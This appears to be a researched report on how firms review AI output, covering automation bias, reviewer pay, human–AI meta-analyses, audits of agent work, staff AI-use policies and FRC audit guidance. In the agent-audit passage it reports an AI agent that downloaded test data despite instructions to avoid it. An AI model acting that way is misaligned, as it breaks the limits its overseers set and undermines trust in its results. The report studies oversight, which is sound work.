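A reviewer who has just seen 200 correct ratings will probably read the next one less carefully. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for a target letter while a mock AI model drew boxes around its suggestions. When the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall but accepted more of the boxes drawn around the wrong letter. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that, in general, human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. Very accurate output can therefore become harder to verify as it improves.

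Checking less can also be rational. In Lijo's model, a worker who knows the AI's error rate and wants to minimise total time will catch about 83% of errors if 5% of drafts are wrong, but only about 15% if 1% are wrong. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error when they leave the firm, so the more accurate tool saves her time without improving the finished work. Quality improves only when the tool becomes accurate enough for her to stop checking altogether.

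Lijo's model leaves out the chance that the reviewer will introduce an error into a correct draft. If she still did so 2% of the time with the better tool, the error rate after review would be about 2.8%, nearly three times the rate without review.

Paying reviewers for accuracy can discourage careful review. If the AI is almost always right, a reviewer who approves everything earns nearly as much as one who checks. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human–AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin and colleagues prove that, under simple accuracy-based pay, the minimum payment needed to sustain a given effort is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, so reducing errors from 5% to 1% raises that minimum fivefold. More complicated pay schemes do not solve the problem if they depend only on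 accuracy.

Real auditors and lawyers also care about their licences and reputations, which should keep them more alert than these models predict. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

In many organisations, nobody checks much of the AI output. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a McKinsey survey in which 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees review everything it produces before use. A similar share said employees check a fifth of it or less. If nobody checks an output, d is zero for that output, however skilled the staff are.

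### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, combined 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the better of the person or the AI working alone.

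*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination of people and AI beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. The residual-error formula predicts this pattern, since a strong AI leaves reviewers few errors to fix and many correct answers they could make wrong.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so people might have worked better with language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with only generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which appeared in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone or AI alone, though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and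 the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual results may be wrong. Still, the main finding has now held in two largely separate sets of experiments.

Physician trials show the same pattern. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored higher than the physicians using it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two earlier randomised trials with GPT-4. In one, access to the model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the other, physicians with access made better decisions about patient care but took more time, and they still did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

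The newer work provides more evidence on how to arrange the collaboration. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways that explain the result.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers as they went along. When people received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the human–AI combination scored 0.31 lower than the better of the human or AI alone. When they received both, the combination scored 0.3 higher, but the uncertainty range included no advantage. No experiment had varied feedback directly.

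Reviewers at professional firms are often in the same position as participants in the studies that gave no feedback. A reviewer who changes a governance rating may not learn for years, if ever, whether she was right.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Researchers have tested few of the usual remedies on professionals. The best supported are an independent second judgment and warnings specific to the case under review. Support for planting test errors is mainly theoretical.

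Citations can help a reviewer judge whether an AI's answer is right. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated the citations thought at least one supported its answer, and on 65.8% otherwise. But when the AI was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, they kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting citation, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported the AI. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a plausible citation can lead a reviewer to abandon a correct answer. Reviewers should look for passages that contradict the AI's answer as well as those that support it.

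How the tool presents its reasoning may also matter. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) asked people to identify which legal provision a piece of online content broke. When the AI was wrong, 74% of answers were right with an "evaluative" display, which helps users weigh the options, and 46% with conventional explanations. A law firm could similarly ask an AI tool for the arguments on both sides of a clause.

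A second reviewer can reduce or increase errors, depending on who is allowed to change the output. The table applies the residual-error formula to reviewers who each correct 60% of errors and spoil 2% of correct outputs, assuming their mistakes are unrelated.

| Who can change the AI's output | Residual error if the AI is wrong 5% of the time | Residual error if the AI is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
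| Nobody | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| One reviewer | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Either of two reviewers | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 3.2% | 0.7% |

If either of two reviewers can make a change alone, they catch more errors but also spoil nearly twice as many correct outputs. When both must agree on a change, they spoil almost no correct outputs, and review helps even with the better model. The advantage shrinks if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes or the second defers to the first. The tiebreaker rule described earlier works on a similar principle and did better than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets.

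Sampling can show whether a tool is good enough to use with less review, but checking one output in 20 cannot correct the other 19. In Lijo's example, the firm would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%.

Sampling can also keep reviewers alert. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus to reviewers who correct them. The reward for careful work then depends on how often the firm plants errors, so it does not disappear as the AI improves. An accounting firm that tried this would have to remove every planted error before the work reached a client.

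Firms should also review some cases that the AI does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food assistance cases. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 did so by also giving some unflagged cases an ordinary review. When the AI flagged all of those errors, the figures were 21 and 27. Ordinary review still helped because it could find errors that the AI could not detect.

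Another approach is to tell the reviewer how far to trust each output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot show how much of this difference came from the traffic light, but it is one of the few to test a remedy on professionals facing AI errors known to the researchers.

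The evidence for general warnings about AI error is weaker. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such warnings made people less likely to absorb an AI's bias, but the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

A tool could instead withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) tested this with clinicians. The method reduced harm overall, but clinicians missed more conditions. A fund manager could likewise take a withheld answer as a sign that nothing is wrong.

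A second model can do some of the reviewing. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. The test did not count false alarms, so it helps estimate the reviewers' detection rate but not their false alarm rate.

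False alarms can be a serious problem for human reviewers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and tested whether AI could catch such errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false. A lawyer who has to investigate every warning may start to dismiss the real ones.

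AI reviewers can also rely too much on a draft. Lijo had a model check figures in short briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewing model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true error rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

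### When an agent delivers a finished product

An agentic system may take dozens of steps before anyone sees its work. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of an error that spoils the result, about 18% of finished products will be wrong. The reviewer sees a polished report that may barely mention the step where the mistake occurred.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested how well reviewers could find errors in a paper describing an AI agent's work. The agent had built software to predict the effects of protein mutations, and the researchers planted errors in the paper. Eight people each had an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the agent's saved records and an AI audit agent that could answer questions about them, and they found an average of 3.5 each. The first group reported 21 problems, but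 only one matched a planted error. The second group reported 33, and 14 matched. The difference is large, though each group had only four people.

AI reviewers also did better with access to the records. When researchers altered 25 of 50 claims from another project, GPT-5.6-Sol had an F1 score of 96.5% with DiscoveryAgent's records and 26.8% with only the report. It did less well with the records of two other agents, where the evidence was present but hard to find. In one test, the researchers removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three AI auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

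Readers of the finished paper could also have missed a problem that nobody planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it, and an audit agent traced the download to a particular round of work. The researchers restored the state saved before that round, tightened the restrictions and reran the later work. Without saved checkpoints, they would have had to start over. An accounting firm that uses agents would benefit from keeping similar records and having someone approve the data and method before the agent writes the report.

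Many organisations limit how much an agent does without human involvement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. It also describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A firm that compares tools only by accuracy could misjudge how much staff time each will need for review.

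Agents can also produce more work than people can review. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

### Do reviewers lose the skill, or never gain it?

Professionals have traditionally learned to judge work by doing it. For *Generative AI in Professional Services*, van der Meulen (2025) interviewed risk assurance consultants at one of the Big Four accounting firms, who increasingly started with an AI draft and spent their effort checking and refining it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that this shift undermines oversight, because people stay competent to oversee work by practicing the tasks that AI now does.

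Some evidence suggests that reviewers do need this experience. The most experienced mammography readers resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the least experienced. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described procedures that had never taken place. Five of six physicians removed the false description, and the least experienced physician left it in. One error reviewed by six people is weak evidence, but a firm whose juniors never do the underlying work should worry about who will catch such errors in ten years.

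Evidence that AI itself reduces skill comes mostly from outside these professions. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* points to colonoscopy, where doctors who had become used to AI found fewer adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) when they worked without it. Other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the decline. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had used AI gave up more readily and did worse on their own. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that automation will lower auditors' motivation and therefore the quality of their judgment, and they have designed two experiments to test this.

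People can learn from working with AI if they find out when it is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues examined three studies with data on each successive decision and found that participants learned to follow the AI more when it was the better judge, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Reviewers need this skill as well as the ability to do the task alone. Van der Meulen's interviewees also described their expertise as shifting towards judgment and ethical evaluation, though people do not always notice which abilities they have lost.

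Classroom training alone is unlikely to be enough, since 20 hours of it did not protect the physicians in Pakistan. A firm could have juniors complete some files without AI, compare their answers with the tool's, and discuss the differences with a senior colleague. This would take time the tool was meant to save, but it would give juniors practice and feedback and show the firm how well its people judge without AI.

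## Should professionals be free to choose whether to use AI?

A firm can have different AI policies for different tasks and people. It might forbid juniors to use AI on some files but expect them to use it on the rest. Its rule for the analyst rating the manufacturer's governance risk might forbid AI for ratings, allow it on request, leave the choice to her, expect her to use it unless she has a reason not to, or require it.

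### From forbidden to required

Hill Dickinson, an international law firm with more than a thousand staff, allows AI use on request. In early 2025, BBC News' *Law firm restricts AI after 'significant' staff use* reported that the firm had blocked general access to several AI tools. The firm told the Law Gazette that this was not a ban. Under a policy from September 2024, staff regained access once a colleague approved the use, and the firm had already granted some requests. It forbids staff to upload client information.

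Other law firms appear to leave the choice to staff but pay them to use AI. CMS offers associates and business services staff a bonus of up to £5,000 (Peacock, 2026, *CMS becomes latest firm to incentivise AI usage*). Shoosmiths has put a second £1 million into a bonus pot to help staff become fluent in AI (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Shoosmiths invests extra £1m in bonus pot to upskill workforce in AI*). Simmons & Simmons rewards "meaningful" use (Cox, 2026, *Simmons brings in new bonus scheme to reward ‘meaningful’ use*). Somebody must then decide which uses count, but simply counting prompts would reward pointless ones.

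KPMG expects its staff to use AI by default. *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that KPMG's annual performance reviews now assess how staff use AI tools. The firm's head of AI workforce told Bloomberg that everyone, including juniors, had a responsibility to bring AI to "all of our work". The article mentions no right to decline, so KPMG is an example of default use, but not of a policy that also lets staff opt out.

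The consulting firm Accenture comes closest to requiring staff to use AI. Burleigh reports that the firm told associate directors and senior managers they would need "regular adoption" of its AI tools to be promoted to leadership roles, and in February 2026 it began monitoring some senior employees' weekly log-ins. The rule exempts staff in 12 European countries, staff on US federal contracts and some joint ventures, but these exemptions apply to whole groups and give no individual the right to decline. *If you want to get promoted, you've got to do the things* (Rogelberg, March 2026) reports that the chief executive, Julie Sweet, said employees must use AI to be eligible for promotion.

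Even this rule doesn't require professionals to use AI on any particular case. A manager could meet a log-in count by using AI every Monday to tidy up her emails, without ever using it for a client judgment. The Big Four firm that van der Meulen studied asked candidates for promotion to show results they had achieved with AI, which are harder to fake than log-ins. One consultant there used AI more because of the promotion rules, although he still couldn't fully believe its output.

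Cost now gives employers a reason to put less pressure on staff to use AI. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported in July that incentives were changing as companies received their AI bills. *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that Accenture, which rewards AI use in general, had capped employees' monthly spending on Anthropic's AI system after some had spent thousands of dollars.

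### The case for choice

A professional sometimes knows things about a case that the tool does not. In Better Society Capital's trial, for example, the AI worked from public information, while the deal leads had inside knowledge of the startups. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who work in or closely study medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One lawyer valued having an associate who had read every document in a case, because the associate might notice a relevant one that the software had missed.

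Professionals can overrate this knowledge, though. In the dermatology experiment, most physicians who wrongly overruled the AI were sticking to a mistaken first answer. Professionals in the interviews trusted their knowledge of the case, but the interviews didn't measure how often it made them right. A firm could find out by asking staff to record why they declined the tool and later checking a sample of those cases.

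A second argument concerns independence. The same lawyer compared software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending with a probation officer who gives an opinion on it. A defence lawyer can cross-examine the officer about her reasoning but cannot question the score this way. Similarly, an auditor who relied on a score she didn't understand would struggle to defend her opinion to a regulator.

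This argument supports a right to reject the tool's output more clearly than a right never to see it. A firm can require the analyst to run the tool and still let her disagree with it. With parallel assessment, the firm would get an AI assessment of every case and keep the analyst's independent one.

Autonomy can matter to staff for other reasons too. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (Cha, Wieczorek and Wong, 2026) reports on workshops with 15 designers of digital products, who weighed AI's efficiency against its effects on their skills and professional worth. Designers rarely owe clients the duties that auditors or lawyers do, so this is only indirect evidence about professional firms.

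Choice may also help people develop well-founded trust. Van der Meulen's interviewees began with drafts and summaries, where mistakes did little harm, and used the firm's own model more as it improved. One manager who had been sceptical said she could hardly do without it. However, the firm also tied promotion to AI use, so we can't tell from the interviews how much they would have come to rely on the model if using it had been voluntary.

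### The case against choice

If each analyst decides whether to use AI, clients who pay the same firm for similar work may get different quality. The people least able to review AI output may also use it most. Managers in van der Meulen's interviews worried that juniors relied on AI heavily without the knowledge to judge its output, while more senior staff considered fewer tasks safe for it. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time. A junior who corrects 30% of its errors leaves 3.5% of outputs wrong, and a senior who corrects 60% leaves 2%, not counting any errors they introduce. If juniors use the tool more often than seniors, the average error rate in the firm's AI-assisted work will be closer to 3.5% than to 2%.

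Unrecorded use is another problem. Over seven days in early 2025, Hill Dickinson detected more than 32,000 hits on ChatGPT, over 3,000 on the Chinese service DeepSeek and almost 50,000 on the writing assistant Grammarly. One visit can generate several hits, so these figures don't show how many people used the tools. But the firm said much of the use broke its AI policy and that it had noticed more staff uploading files. The UK's data protection regulator responded that firms should not outlaw AI and "drive staff to use it under the radar". Unapproved use is therefore at least as strong an argument against strict policies as against free choice.

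Optional use makes the record of approved tools harder to interpret. If a file doesn't mention AI, the analyst may have worked without it, or she may have used it and not said so, perhaps out of embarrassment. One of Yu and Talwalkar's participants said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. A consultant told van der Meulen that if a colleague asked whether he had relied only on Copilot, he would wonder whether he had made a mistake or aroused suspicion.

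A firm can let staff choose whether to use AI and still require them to record, yes or no, whether they used it on each file. But staff will answer honestly only if neither answer puts them at a disadvantage, and tying bonuses or promotions to AI use gives them a reason to exaggerate it.

People may also abandon a useful tool after one visible error, although none of the 12 interviewees in van der Meulen's study rejected AI outright for that reason. One manager asked the firm's model about US rules on financial controls, got a very strange answer, and stopped trusting it for that subject. Another consultant found that a tool's output on a client project didn't match reality, and spent eight to ten hours of a weekend checking everything by hand. A consultant who had found the firm's model "awful" at first returned to it when it improved.

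This is weak evidence that professionals overreact to errors. The manager's caution applied to one high-stakes subject, where it may have been sensible. Still, if people quit after a tool's first mistake, almost everyone would eventually abandon even a good one. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time and its errors are independent, about 64% of people would encounter at least one error in their first 20 uses. Whether they should stop depends on how often they would be wrong without the tool, which few people track.

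### Why professionals decline AI

Several of Yu and Talwalkar's participants worried about professional liability or about losing their licence or reputation. Some were unsure who would be liable after a mistake, and that uncertainty can itself put people off using AI. Some vendors promise to compensate law firms for their chatbots' errors, but one participant pointed out that the lawyer is still responsible to the client.

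Participants also described tools that fitted badly into existing work. A tool that adds steps is unattractive to someone already overworked, even if its answers are good. For example, if the governance analyst has to copy the manufacturer's filings into a separate system and then reformat the results, she may decline to use the tool only because it takes too long. The firm could mistake this for resistance to AI and offer her training, when it needs to fix the software.

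Seven of the 16 said AI decisions were harder to understand than human ones, which made mistakes harder to spot. Some preferred chatbots because chatbots could answer follow-up questions. That makes a tool more comfortable to use but not necessarily safer. When consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's analysis, they got more elaborate arguments for the same conclusion.

The same kind of tool can be popular in one profession and rare in another. Participants described AI as useful for finding and organising documents in law, journalism and the public sector, but said doctors seldom used it to go through patient histories. Doctors already had validated methods and doubted what AI would add. The sample included only two people from law and none from accounting or investment, so the findings suggest possible reasons but don't show how common they are in those firms.

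Van der Meulen's interviews also show confusion about the rules. One consultant said he sometimes spent more time checking the requirements for using AI than working. Another wanted written permission from a senior colleague before giving the tool client data, while a third completely trusted the firm's safeguards. Some apparent choices about AI may therefore be guesses about what the firm allows. Enjoyment also matters. One manager liked designing her own slides and expected less satisfaction from having AI do it.

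### How choice distorts measurement

Suppose a firm has 100 analysts. The 40 stronger ones get 80% of their judgments right, and the other 60 get 70% right. The firm offers everyone an AI tool that has no effect on accuracy, and the 40 stronger analysts adopt it because they like trying new things. Users are right 80% of the time and non-users 70%, so the tool appears to raise accuracy by ten percentage points.

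If the firm instead gives the tool to 50 analysts at random, each group will on average contain 20 stronger and 30 weaker analysts, and both will be right 74% of the time. The group with the tool could still get 23 of the stronger analysts by chance, which would create a gap of 1.2 percentage points. With more analysts, such gaps get smaller.

| Who uses the tool | True effect on users | Users' accuracy | Non-users' accuracy | Apparent effect |
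|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 stronger analysts, by choice | none | 80% | 70% | +10 points |
| 50 analysts, at random | none | 74% on average | 74% on average | none on average |
| The 40 stronger analysts, by choice | −5 points | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| The 60 weaker analysts, by choice | +5 points | 75% | 80% | −5 points |

Self-selection can therefore make a harmful tool look useful and a useful one look harmful.

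Comparing each analyst with her own earlier record removes the effect of lasting differences in skill, and would correctly show no benefit from the useless tool. The comparison can still mislead if something else changes when she adopts the tool, such as a move to easier companies. When use is optional, she can also choose case by case, and if she uses the tool only on simple files, her AI-assisted work will look better even if the tool doesn't help.

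A firm can let professionals choose whether to use an AI tool and still measure its effect by offering it to a random group. Suppose it offers the tool to 50 random analysts, 40% of them use it, and it raises the users' accuracy by five points. The 50 analysts will then score about two points higher on average than those who weren't offered the tool, and dividing two by 0.4 gives the five-point benefit to users. This works if the offer itself doesn't affect those who decline and nobody in the other group gets access to the tool. A field experiment with Microsoft Copilot, an AI office assistant, likewise assigned access at random.

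### The company that ordered a doubling

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) had to deal with self-selection at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, which he measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) accepted per engineer per month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

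Before they used AI, early adopters already produced nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues. Simply comparing users with non-users would have counted much of that difference as an effect of the tools. To avoid this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and used coworkers whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends.

Average output roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers link developers' own adoption and continued use of AI to output about 1.5 times as high. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and most of the gain came with continued use. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so the researchers can't determine how much of it came from AI.

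Even the 1.5 is uncertain, because developers still chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. Productive developers may use AI more because they have more work under way. In a simpler model, adoption raised output by about 42%. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted put the gain at about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

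The study is also weak evidence for making AI compulsory. The order applied to everybody on the same date, and the researchers had no similar company without such an order to compare it with. Output changed little when the order was made. The company had also made success easier by paying for AI tools without spending limits. Monthly spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, a rate that would use up Accenture's $29 cap in about a day.

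The extra output doubled each reviewer's load, because the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded to cover about 84% of changes. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that measure misses many defects.

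The size of the productivity gain probably does not carry over to professional judgment. Developers can run automated tests on code and reverse a bad change, but an investor may be unable to undo a bad purchase. A firm also does not benefit from producing twice as many governance ratings if they are less accurate. The self-selection and the strain on reviewers seem more likely to carry over, because keen professionals can also adopt tools first, and a partner has limited time to read what her staff produce. She might sign more drafts without comment, much as the company's reviewers did.

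### Can staff still decline when deadlines assume AI?

The chief technology officer set an output target, and developers could choose when to adopt AI. Yet only 36 developers in the study worked without recorded AI use after February 2026, when the last of the new models covered by the study came out. The target may have made it impractical to decline, but the tools may also have become useful enough that few developers wanted to. It isn't possible to tell from these numbers which explanation is right.

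Van der Meulen's interviewees described AI as a way to keep up with deadlines and billable hours. One senior consultant had serious worries about its effect on human thinking but felt he had to use it to stay competitive. A formal right to decline is of little use to someone in that position. He and colleagues also cite interview research on a "productivity pressure paradox", in which managers raise expectations without giving staff time to learn the tools and so undermine the gains they want.

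Suppose a governance report takes ten hours without AI and six with it, including the time needed to check its output. The analyst writes 20 reports a month, and the firm allows six hours for each. If she declines AI on four, she needs 16 extra hours. She has to work late or miss deadlines unless she uses AI on cases where she thinks it's unsuitable. She could also save time by checking the AI's work less carefully. The pathology experiment found that experts relied more on AI's estimates under time pressure.

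The firm would have to allow enough time for analysts to use this right. If it expects them to decline AI on a fifth of reports, it should allow an average of 6.8 hours per report. It could ask for a brief reason each time, such as missing information or a client's refusal to let the firm share its data, and keep analysts' refusals out of their appraisals. The firm should also track refusals when it shortens deadlines. If they almost disappear while the mix of cases stays the same, analysts have probably lost the choice in practice.

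## How do firms approve AI tools and monitor them in use?

Analysts who are free to use AI can normally choose only from tools their firm has approved. The approval process is easiest to see in audit, because the UK's quality-management standard for audit firms covers their technology and the regulator has examined how the largest firms test it.

That regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) in March for the central teams at audit firms that build AI tools and write the methods for using them. GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human* describes it as codifying emerging good practice, and adds that no identified audit failures prompted it. The guidance is therefore a good guide to what careful firms think they should do, but weaker evidence of which precautions work.

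### Three risks to an audit

A language model can invent, omit or distort information, and it can reason badly or contradict itself. The person using the tool can also cause faulty output. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and its outdated facts lead the tool to neglect things that matter this year. When a system has several components, a small error in one can grow as others build on it.

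Staff can misuse correct output. For example, a tool might correctly find and summarise every lease in a stack of contracts. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of everything in the contracts may not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

Even if the tool works and staff follow their instructions, the firm's own method may also breach auditing standards, because AI often produces a different kind of evidence. An auditor who tests 40 contracts by hand gets strong evidence about those 40, while a tool that reads all 10,000 may provide only weak evidence about each. The FRC doesn't require the two procedures to be equally persuasive, but the firm must not overstate what the AI's output shows, and the audit as a whole must still meet the standards.

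A more capable model should produce fewer flawed outputs, but it does little to stop staff from misreading a summary or the firm from misjudging its value as evidence. People may also rely on the model for more than the firm intended because its output is usually right.

### Four safeguards, and how they trade off

The FRC groups the remedies for deficient output into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. Design covers the choice of model, the steps the tool follows and the rules it must obey, such as citing a source for every statement. To certify a tool, the firm examines its inputs and structure and tests its output. Education and governance determine when and how staff may use it. Human review covers the finished output and, for an agentic system, oversight at set points, such as before the system takes a particular action.

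Firms decide how much testing, training and review a tool needs, and more of one can justify less of another. If a tool does consistently well in tests and trained staff use it properly, lighter review may be enough. Reviewers have more to check when staff write their own prompts, because central test results are then a poorer guide to the tool's output. A central team can try its own prompt on hundreds of documents, but it can't test prompts that auditors haven't written yet. If one auditor asks for "key risks" and another for "anything unusual", they may get different lists from the same minutes. A library of tested prompts avoids much of this problem, though it can't cover every question an auditor might reasonably ask.

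Review can only partly compensate for a tool's errors, as the trials with physicians showed. A firm that tests a tool too little and tells staff to check its output more carefully may get worse results than it expects. The FRC partly allows for this, since its reasons for controlling a tool more tightly include doubts about whether review will reliably catch the tool's errors.

A firm may also accept a more error-prone tool if it makes the whole audit safer. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 contracts contain revenue errors. A random sample of 50 contracts would include 0.5 of these on average. A tool that selects 50 contracts and misses four of the ten with errors still gives an auditor the other six to review. A fairer comparison is with an experienced auditor's own selection, which would usually target risk too.

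### Board minutes, from design to the audit file

One of the FRC's worked examples is a hypothetical tool that summarises board minutes, a task the ICAS researchers also studied. The software first divides the minutes into passages with fixed labels, so that the summary can cite them. The model then summarises each meeting, identifies themes across the meetings, and combines the results. Working in steps makes the model less likely to drop or distort something than doing everything at once. Specialists write the prompts, instructing the model to include a matter when in doubt and to cite a passage for every point.

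Before releasing the tool, the firm tests it on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and rewrites prompts that work badly. The firm doesn't require perfect accuracy. Staff training covers the errors found in testing and warns that the tool's answers sound confident even when they are wrong. Auditors have to use the prepared prompts, and anyone who wants to change one can consult the central technical team.

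On an audit, the auditor has to read the minutes herself to check that the tool's summary is complete and accurate. She examines the cited passages more closely if the summary conflicts with what she knows about the company or affects her assessment of risk. She records in her file that she used the tool, how its output influenced her further work, and what she concluded about the minutes. The firm keeps the records of the tool's design and testing centrally.

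Because the auditor reads the full minutes, she has a chance of noticing a paragraph missing from the summary, but the tool saves her less time. The hypothetical firm considered whether a more complex system might make the full reading unnecessary, but could not be confident of this with current models. Even with the full reading, this is AI-first work, and an auditor who has just read a tidy summary may skim the passages it left out, which the file wouldn't show. In the FRC's example, the file doesn't have to list her corrections either, so the firm couldn't use its files to work out how often the summaries are wrong.

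### When nobody checks each output

The FRC's other worked example is a tool that picks contracts for an auditor to test. It extracts terms that may indicate a risk of misstated revenue, such as refunds or contingent payments, evaluates the less clear ones, and calculates a risk score for each contract. The auditor then tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

| | Board minutes | Contract review |
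|---|---|---|
| Output | A summary with citations | A risk score for each contract and a list of those to test |
| Prompts | Written centrally | Written centrally |
| Central testing | Summaries for companies of different sizes and sectors | Each prompt, the scoring and the whole tool, including some deliberately ambiguous cases |
| Human check | The whole summary against the minutes | Whether the selection fits what the auditor knows about the company, plus anything the tool refers to her |
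| Audit file | Use of the tool, its influence on further work, and conclusions | Why the tool was suitable, which contracts it selected and why, and the tests performed |

By default, nobody checks whether the tool scored each contract correctly. Its accuracy in testing is therefore a good guide to its accuracy in use, and the firm has to consider that accuracy when it sets the score threshold for sending contracts to the auditor. A lower threshold sends the auditor more contracts and misses fewer risky ones.

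Auditors are supposed to watch for signs that the unselected contracts are riskier than expected, but they do this while testing the selected ones. As with any AI filter, testing a random sample of the unselected items would be a more direct check.

Many audit tasks are already too large for anyone to review each item. *Audit's not so secret agents*, an article in the accountancy body ACCA's AB magazine, reports that EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year and that staff use it on about 160,000 audits. That averages almost nine million lines per audit, which would take an auditor about 2,400 hours to read at one line per second, more than a working year. In April 2026, EY handed part of this work to AI agents. When people can't review every item, firms have to rely mainly on the tool's design and testing to protect against errors.

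### Approval for one use

The FRC treats certification as approval of a tool for a particular use. The asset manager in the earlier example might test a tool on 300 proxy statements and find that it extracts executive pay accurately. That would be good reason to let analysts use it for pay data, but it would show very little about whether the tool can rate governance risk. Rating that risk requires different abilities, so the firm would need different test cases and probably a different kind of reviewer.

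The firm still has to decide how broadly to define a use. A single approval for "summarising documents" covers many tasks, but the firm has to test the tool on everything from board minutes to loan agreements. An approval for "summarising board minutes" is easier to test, but staff will need further approvals for other documents. A broad approval with narrow tests is the worst combination, because staff will reasonably assume that someone has tested the tool for whatever they are doing.

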